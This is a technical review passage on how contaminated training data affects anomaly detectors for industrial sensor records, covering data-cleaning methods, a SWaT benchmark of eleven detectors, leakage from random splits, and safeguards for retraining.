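Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, use the unstable start of training to find outliers. Their method, Bopeto, trains an autoencoder for only ten iterations. After each iteration, it computes the cosine similarity between every row and its reconstruction, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. For each row, it then calculates the standard deviation of the changes in similarity from one iteration to the next.

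For example, if a row's similarity goes 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, every change is 0.10, so the standard deviation of the changes is zero. If it goes 0.60, 0.90, 0.50, 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.33. Bopeto passes these numbers to Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, and deletes the rows that it flags. Any detector can then train on the rest.

The tests used ten datasets of network traffic, card payments, heart recordings and images, none with sensor readings from a plant. Masakuna and colleagues contaminated each training set at nine levels, from 7.2% to 41.2% for the heart recordings. Bopeto kept at least 90% of the normal rows, but it worked poorly when contamination was above about 23%. It also deleted rows from clean data. The user does not have to supply a contamination rate, but Isolation Forest still needs a cutoff, which it sets internally.

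Cleaning mostly helped the simple detectors among the seven tested. Averaged over the datasets, it raised the F1 of local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a row with the density around its neighbours, from 0.23 to 0.50, but raised the autoencoder's F1 only from 0.72 to 0.74. The autoencoder's small gain fits poorly with the common claim, which Masakuna and colleagues repeat, that autoencoders readily memorise anomalies, though they did not measure memorisation directly. They also set the detectors' thresholds on labelled validation data, so the experiments do not show how contamination affects a threshold learned from the training data.

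Bopeto may be less suited to plant records than to network traffic, because cosine similarity barely changes when one sensor is wrong. If 50 scaled sensors all read 0.5 and one jumps to 1.0, the cosine similarity between the old row and the new one is still 0.99.

### Ten to fifty per cent of the anomalies

Koh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTrendLike*, tested how contamination affects one neural detector without any cleaning. AdaTrendLike splits each sensor's history into a slow trend and a remainder, learns a probability distribution for the trend, and gives high scores to unlikely trends. The researchers added 10% to 50% of the abnormal rows in each test set to the training data and retrained the detector.

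These percentages are shares of the anomalies. The contaminated share of the training data is much lower and differs between datasets. The table gives the approximate range of that share, calculated from the dataset sizes, and the F1 score before any rows were added. The spacecraft and server datasets come from NASA, eBay and a large internet company.

| Dataset | Share of training data | F1 before | Effect |
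|---|---|---|---|
| SMD (servers) | 0.4–2.0% | 0.20 | Little |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 1.3–6.2% | 0.31 | Little |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 3.9–16.8% | 0.38 | Little |
| SWaT (water treatment) | 1.1–5.2% | 0.85 | Worse |
| PSM (servers) | 1.8–8.4% | 0.69 | Worse |

SMAP had the most contamination, but detection on it suffered little, so the amount of contamination alone does not explain the results. Koh and colleagues explain the difference by the kind of anomaly. The spacecraft anomalies are mostly spikes and abrupt changes, which a model of smooth trends does not easily learn. Many SWaT anomalies are smooth and gradual, and the detector learned them as normal variation. On PSM, the learned variance grew to cover the bad rows, an example of masking.

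Another possible explanation is that the detector had less to lose on the three datasets that suffered little, because it already did badly on them before contamination. Koh and colleagues ran the test on the full test set and on only the rows they had not moved into training, which rules out overlap as the cause. But they chose each threshold to give the best F1 on labelled data, so the test again doesn't measure the damage to a threshold set from contaminated scores.

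### What a filter cannot tell apart

Every method described so far treats rare or isolated data as suspect, even though some rare plant data are normal and some faults occur often enough to look normal.

Suppose a plant runs a weekly cleaning cycle that takes 3 hours and 22 minutes, or 2% of the time. Ten weeks of readings at one per second give 6,048,000 rows, of which 120,960 come from cleaning. Another 30,240 rows, or 0.5%, contain an error in a single sensor. To be safe, an engineer deletes the 5% of rows with the highest anomaly scores.

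The cleaning rows are likely to score highest, because the cycle changes many instruments at once. If the cycle opens ten valves that stay shut the rest of the time, ECOD adds 3.9 for each valve, or 39 in total, while a single error code adds at most 15.6. The 5% trim then deletes all the cleaning rows. In the best case, it also deletes 30,240 faulty rows and 151,200 ordinary ones, so only a tenth of the deleted rows are faulty. Trimming only 1% would be worse, because it would delete half of the cleaning rows and none of the faulty ones.

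After training on the trimmed record, the detector raises an alarm during every weekly clean. If the engineer sets the threshold at the highest remaining score, and refitting hardly changes the scores, new data resembling the ordinary rows that the trim deleted will also trigger alarms. The false alarms from cleaning and ordinary operation then total about seven and a half hours a week. Operators may mute the detector during cleaning, and would miss any real fault that occurs then.

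Sorting the rows into modes by valve position and trimming each mode separately would keep 95% of the cleaning rows. But if one of the ten cleaning cycles went wrong, that cycle makes up 10% of its mode, so a 5% trim leaves at least half of it in the training data.

A slow drift can contaminate the training data without making any single row look unusual. If a level sensor's reading drifts up by 0.5 mm a day, it moves 35 mm in ten weeks, less than half the 80 mm standard deviation of the tank's level. On a pressure line held at a steady value, a larger drift would put the oldest and newest rows at the two extremes, and a trim would delete both. If the cause is a worn pump rather than a faulty sensor, the newest rows best describe how the plant now runs. Even when trained on uncontaminated data, AdaTrendLike missed one of the SWaT attacks that Koh and colleagues examined closely, because the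 changes were gradual.

Cleaning methods can rate a long fault as more normal than normal operation. If a level sensor sticks at 612 mm for five of the 70 days, the fault affects 7% of the rows, more than a 5% trim can remove. The value is near the middle of the sensor's range, so ECOD gives it a low outlier score. DBSCAN looks for dense groups, and thousands of rows with the same level are denser than the rows around them. CLEANet could also miss the fault if it searches the whole record for neighbours, because each faulty window closely resembles the ones just before and after it. If it searched small random batches instead, a faulty window would have fewer such neighbours and would stand out more.

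Engineers can tell these cases apart using information other than the scores. A maintenance log records the cleaning cycles. A water balance can reveal the stuck sensor, because 2.5 m³/h flowing into a tank with a floor area of 1.5 m² and no outflow raises the level by about 280 mm in ten minutes. The balance would hold during a cleaning cycle if the flow meters cover all the pipes. The drift is too small for the balance to reveal, at less than a litre of water a day in that tank, so engineers need to compare the sensor with a calibrated instrument.

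Masakuna and colleagues recommend that people check the deleted points. Checking 302,400 rows one by one is impractical, but the rows come in blocks. The ten cleaning cycles would appear as ten long stretches at weekly intervals, which an operator could recognise in minutes.

### Retraining on live data

Plants change, so a detector trained only once will eventually raise too many false alarms. Retraining on recent data fixes this, but it can also add new faults to the training data. The same safeguards help against accidental faults and deliberate corruption of that data.

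Retraining only on rows that the current detector accepts is a safeguard against dirty data, but it can make the detector steadily stricter. Suppose the detector sets its threshold every week at the 99th percentile of the accepted scores. The first threshold rejects 1% of normal rows. The second is the 99th percentile of the remaining scores, so it rejects 1.99% of all normal rows. After ten weeks the detector rejects about 10% of normal rows, and after a year about 41%. Operators can prevent this by reviewing rejected stretches and returning the normal ones to the training data.

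Limiting how much the model can change at each retraining is also not enough by itself. A threshold that can rise by at most 2% a week can still reach 2.8 times its original value in a year. A sensor that drifts by 0.5 mm a day moves only 3.5 mm between weekly retrainings, but 182 mm in a year. Each new model therefore has to be compared with a fixed reference, such as the first model or a few weeks of data that engineers have checked by hand. If it differs too much from the reference, someone should find out whether the plant changed or the data went bad.

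Engineers can also keep a set of recorded faults and test each new model on them before it goes live. If the old model detected a jammed level sensor and the new one does not, the new training data probably contain a similar fault. Waiting a few weeks between recording data and training on them gives staff time to find faults and mark the affected periods. If engineers keep old models and their training data, they can return to an earlier version when they later find a fault in the newer data.

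## What happened to eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

Most experiments on contaminated training data compare a new method with a few rivals that its designers chose. Ozbek and colleagues, who were not proposing a method of their own, published a benchmark in August 2026 that measures how much accuracy each of eleven existing detectors loses when bad rows are added to its SWaT training data.

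### How the benchmark works

The data pool has 449,919 rows, one per second, and 44 columns. Attacks make up 54,621 rows (12%). For ten of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the rows at random into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets, each with the same share of attack rows. Removing the attack rows from the training set left about 276,700 normal rows. Five slower detectors trained on a random sample of 50,000 of these rows.

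The eleventh detector, LSTM-AE, is an autoencoder that takes windows of 30 consecutive rows as input, so it was trained on an unbroken stretch of SWaT's normal file instead of shuffled rows. Its test data came from the second half of the attack file.

The researchers set the amount of contamination at 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training rows, which is about 2,770 rows at the lowest level and 27,670 at the highest. They used three kinds:

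- Random injection adds attack rows picked at random, as might happen when someone exports a period without noticing the attack in it.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack rows closest to the average normal row.
- Feature noise adds no rows. It adds Gaussian noise to some of the normal rows, with a standard deviation 0.15 times that of each column, and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1.

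After each training run, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on the uncontaminated validation set, which includes labelled attacks, and applied it to the test set. They used three random seeds, for a total of 33 clean runs and 396 contaminated ones.

They tuned some detectors more than others. They tried 426 configurations of the plain autoencoder and 216 of LSTM-AE, and chose among them partly by F1 under 10% similarity-targeted injection. They also tuned PCA and the one-class SVM, and left the rest at or near default settings.

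### Results

The table gives each detector's F1 after clean training and its largest loss across the twelve combinations of contamination type and amount.

| Detector | What a row's score measures | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | How few random splits separate it from other rows | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| HBOS | How rare each reading is in that sensor's histogram | 0.771 | 0.007 |
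| PCA | Length of the residual | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a smooth boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| MCD | Robust distance from the centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| CBLOF | Distance from large clusters of training rows | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| LSTM-AE | Reconstruction error over 30 rows | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training row | 0.848 | 0.648 |
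| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density around it, compared with its 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Variation in the angles to its 10 nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 |

The four best detectors on clean data, LSTM-AE, LOF, ABOD and the autoencoder, each scored at least 0.30 lower in their worst condition. HBOS and PCA, which scored much lower than those four on clean data, never fell below 0.76. KNN, LOF and ABOD fell to between 0.20 and 0.22, about what a detector would score by raising an alarm on every row (0.217).

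A detector can be unaffected by contamination and still miss many attacks. Isolation Forest lost no performance when trained on contaminated data, but it missed 42% of attack rows even when trained on clean data, compared with 31% for PCA and 14% for LOF.

Random injection did the most damage. At 1%, it cut F1 from 0.876 to about 0.398 for LOF, from 0.848 to 0.335 for KNN, from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD and from 0.881 to 0.440 for LSTM-AE. Injecting more rows hardly hurt LSTM-AE further, while the plain autoencoder declined gradually, to about 0.566 at 10%. Similarity-targeted injection did little harm in small amounts but severely damaged LOF, KNN and ABOD in larger ones. Feature noise barely affected any detector.

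### Why a handful of rows can be enough

KNN scores a row by its distance to the fifth-nearest training row, so five attack rows close together in the training data are enough to make later readings near them look normal. LOF and ABOD need somewhat larger groups because LOF uses 20 neighbours and ABOD uses 10. The group size needed does not depend on the length of the record. Five rows are 0.01% of a 50,000-row sample, and they would still hide an attack if another million normal rows were added.

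With PCA, by contrast, a fixed number of bad rows has less effect in a longer record, because an abnormal direction enters the principal subspace only if it has enough variance.

SWaT's longest attack accounts for about two thirds of its attack rows, so a 1% random injection adds about 1,800 similar rows from that one attack. A detector that accepted the whole attack as normal could not score an F1 above 0.51, even if it caught every other attack without a false alarm.

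This also helps explain the delayed effect of similarity-targeted injection. At 1%, it adds the 7% of available attack rows that look most like average operation. The clean detector probably already missed many of those, and the other attacks still have no close neighbours in the training data. At 10%, it adds 72% of the available attack rows, so the selection differs little from a random one.

### Why PCA and the histograms barely moved

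PCA summarises about 277,000 rows in one mean and one set of directions. Scaling every column to run from 0 to 1 limits the variance that attack rows can add when they make up 1% of the data. At 10%, however, an attack that changes three sensors could add a variance of up to about 0.25, as much as a valve that is open half the time, so scaling alone cannot explain why PCA held up at that level. The injected rows also came from many attacks on different equipment, and few of those attacks would have moved their sensors across the full range.

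HBOS averages in a similar way, one sensor at a time. It sorts each sensor's readings into ten bins and scores a reading as −log₂(h + 0.1), where h is the height of its bin, scaled so that the whole histogram has an area of 1. If all the injected rows, 1% of the record, fall into a bin that was empty before, that bin's score drops from 3.3 to 2.3. A bin that holds half the training rows scores −2.4, so the attack readings still stand out.

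Isolation Forest builds each of its 100 trees from 256 rows. At 1% contamination, a tree contains two or three attack rows on average, too few to form a dense group.

These results do not contradict the earlier example, in which one reading rotated the first principal component by 90 degrees. That reading lay 60 units from the centre, whereas two rows in this benchmark, each with 44 values between 0 and 1, can be at most 6.6 units apart. The noise and regular bursts that Dutta and colleagues used to corrupt PASAD's training data were also harsher than the noise in this benchmark.

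The neural detectors fall between these groups. The plain autoencoder had an extra disadvantage because its layers have 256, 128 and 64 units, and even the narrowest is wider than its 44-value input. The network therefore does not have to compress a row, and little besides dropout and early stopping discourages it from learning to copy attack rows.

### Why the robust estimator did not come out ahead

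The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) lost 0.126 in F1, nearly three times as much as PCA, even though it fits its centre and covariance to the most compact half of the rows and so should be able to ignore the 1% to 9% that are bad. It also had the lowest clean F1 of all, 0.726.

MCD's high breakdown point is of little use here because it protects against arbitrarily extreme readings, which can't occur on a 0-to-1 scale. To get this protection, MCD ignores about half the normal rows, and when these include whole operating modes, the threshold has to rise.

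The long attack may also have hurt MCD directly. The estimator selects the most compact half of the rows, and a plant held in one unusual state for hours produces a very compact group. If part of that group enters the selected half, MCD treats it as normal. The benchmark does not test this explanation. MCD's results also varied more between seeds than those of most detectors, with a standard deviation of 0.056 in its clean miss rate. However, its loss of F1 is about ten times the variation in its clean F1.

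### Near-copies on both sides of the split

The random split makes this experiment harder to interpret. SWaT's rows are one second apart, and a tank's level hardly changes in a second, so a random split puts almost identical rows in the training and test sets. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) calls this "adjacency leakage". *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of 18 earlier surveys, describes it as a recurring weakness of the field that inflates F1.

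The effect was large in *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a water-quality dataset with readings every second or two. A random forest trained on labelled examples to classify water quality scored an F1 of 0.976 with a random split and 0.341 when the test data came after the training data. With the random split, a classifier that uses the five nearest neighbours "effectively looks up the answer". Classifying water quality is a different task from anomaly detection, but the neighbour detectors on SWaT rely on the same kind of lookup.

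On SWaT, the leakage probably exaggerates the collapse of KNN, LOF and ABOD by inflating their clean F1 and lowering their contaminated F1. In the clean runs, their 50,000 training rows include about one for every eight seconds of normal operation. A normal test row therefore usually has five training rows within about 20 seconds on either side, so its score is very low and false alarms are rare.

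In the contaminated runs, the leakage instead makes attacks harder to detect. The 1% level adds one training row for every 20 attack seconds in the pool, so a typical attack row in the test set has five injected rows within about 50 seconds of it. If Ozbek and colleagues drew the 50,000-row sample after the injection, only about 495 attack rows remain, or one per 110 seconds, which is still more than enough for the leakage to affect a long attack. If they injected the rows after sampling, attack rows make up about 5% of the training set instead of 1%.

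The experiment measures whether a detector misses an attack after learning from other seconds of the same attack. A plant is more likely to have an unnoticed fault in its training data and a different fault later. Neighbour detectors might cope much better with that, because the later fault's readings would have no near-copies in the training data.

LSTM-AE has this problem too, even though its training and test windows come from separate stretches. Its injected rows come from the same random training set as the other detectors', and that set covers the whole attack file, including the half used to test LSTM-AE. The injected rows are also seconds apart, so a window of 30 of them would not look like a real 30-second window. It would span about ten minutes of an attack if the rows are in time order, and unrelated moments if they are not.

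A gap between the training and test rows removes the nearest copies. *ShaTS* (2025), which explains detectors' decisions, divides SWaT into 1,000-second segments, splits each into training, validation and test parts, and leaves 50 seconds between the parts. However, the longest attack spans about 36 segments, so it still appears in both the training and test data. Preventing this would require keeping each attack entirely in one set.

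Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that the random split can separate neighbouring rows. Their ranking may also reflect which rows each detector learned normal operation from. LSTM-AE used SWaT's normal file, while the other ten apparently used the intervals between attacks.

### What the clean thresholds and mild noise left out

Contaminated data can distort a detector's means, scales, subspace and threshold. Ozbek and colleagues chose every threshold on clean, labelled validation data, so their results measure only the damage to the model. PCA's loss of 0.045 is therefore a poor guide to the loss at a plant that sets its threshold from the same contaminated data it trains on.

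If an engineer sets PCA's threshold at the 99.9th percentile of its training scores, only 279 of the roughly 279,500 training rows can score above it under 1% random injection. Even if all 279 were attack rows, they would be only 10% of the 2,767 injected. Test attacks come from the same pool as the injected rows, so the detector would catch at most about 10% of them, compared with 69% in the clean benchmark. Its F1 could not exceed about 0.18, even though the injected rows barely change PCA's subspace.

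The feature noise is too mild to represent faulty sensors. For a tank level with a standard deviation of 80 mm, it shifts readings by about 12 mm. If it affects 10% of the rows, it raises the column's variance by only 0.2%. An error code of 9,999 mm is more than 100 standard deviations from the mean. Ozbek and colleagues added the noise after scaling and clipped the noisy values, so it could not affect the scaling either. They say that their result does not cover biased, coordinated or long-lasting sensor faults. They also deleted invalid rows before training, so the benchmark has no missing values to fill in.

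The benchmark therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that PCA tolerates a modest share of contaminated rows with plausible values when the data are already soundly scaled and there is a clean way to set the threshold.

### Trucks and servers

The best comparison comes from *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, which Donné, Davis and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference on equipment health. They tested nine methods, three of which also appear in the SWaT benchmark. One dataset records failures of the air-pressure system in Scania trucks, with 76,000 rows and 170 columns, and another comes from 28 server machines. They measured accuracy by PRC-AUC, which needs no threshold, so their results, like the SWaT results, leave out any damage that contamination does to the threshold.

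The table compares relative losses. The SWaT column gives each detector's largest loss in F1 with up to 9% of the final training set contaminated. The other columns give the loss in PRC-AUC at the stated contamination level.

| Detector | SWaT, up to 9% | Trucks, 6.4% | Servers, 8.3% | Trucks, 46% | Servers, 61% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0% | 1% | 6% | 14% | 50% |
| One-class SVM | 8% | 12% | 9% | 69% | 47% |
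| Autoencoder | 35% | 21% | 16% | 55% | 29% |

Below 10% contamination, the detectors rank in the same order on all three datasets, with Isolation Forest the most stable and the autoencoder the least. At high contamination the order changes. On the server data, the autoencoder lost the least accuracy of the three detectors, and Isolation Forest lost half. Isolation Forest's stability on SWaT may therefore not carry over to a plant with much dirtier records.

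These losses are not directly comparable. Donné and colleagues started with data that were already contaminated (1.7% of rows were abnormal for the trucks and 4.5% for the servers), so they did not measure the loss relative to training on clean data. They raised contamination by deleting normal rows rather than adding abnormal ones. At 46% contamination, only about 2% of the trucks' original normal rows remained, so part of the loss may come from having too little normal data.

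As on SWaT, not every detector designed to resist contamination did so. RDA is an autoencoder that separates sparse errors much as robust PCA does. On the trucks, its accuracy fell 7% at 6.4% contamination, less than the plain autoencoder's, but 88% at 46% contamination. SRR, which repeatedly deletes the highest-scoring rows and retrains an autoencoder on the rest, was 8.5% more accurate on the trucks at 46% contamination than at the start.

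How tightly the abnormal rows are grouped seems to matter too. For each server, Donné and colleagues divided the average distance between normal rows by the average distance between abnormal rows, so the ratio is high when the abnormal rows are tightly grouped. The autoencoder tended to lose less performance on servers with a high ratio, but the correlation was only 0.40, so the ratio explained about 16% of the variation. The SWaT results fit this loosely, since randomly injecting rows from all the attacks usually did more harm than adding only the rows nearest the average.

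### Water quality and neighbour detectors

In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu (2025) trained a transformer, a type of neural network, to reconstruct readings from GECCO, a real water-quality dataset with nine variables. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance, fell from 0.760 to 0.631 when the training data included its labelled anomalies (1.43% of the data). That 17% loss is much smaller than the 50% that LSTM-AE lost on SWaT at 1% contamination, and the contamination was more realistic because the anomalies were already in the training data.

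They then trained the same network with loss functions meant to be less sensitive to outliers. With anomalies in the GECCO training data, the Huber loss scored 0.597, slightly below the ordinary squared error but within the variation between runs. Soft-DTW, which tolerates small shifts in time, scored 0.696. The Huber loss probably did not help because GECCO's anomalies last 33 time steps on average and form patterns, which the network can still learn when the influence of single large errors is limited.

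There is less evidence about neighbour detectors outside SWaT. *A comparative investigation of data-driven approaches based on one-class classifiers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) included LOF, nearest neighbours and ABOD in a study of a simulated ship's gas turbine that also examined tolerance to contaminated data. All the detectors did well on some of the usual measures but differed clearly on some of the study's new ones. The cleaning experiments by Masakuna and colleagues are more informative. Deleting suspect rows helped LOF far more than the autoencoder, which suggests that contamination damages LOF even without SWaT's second-by-second near-copies. The experiments do not show how much of the loss on SWaT those copies caused.
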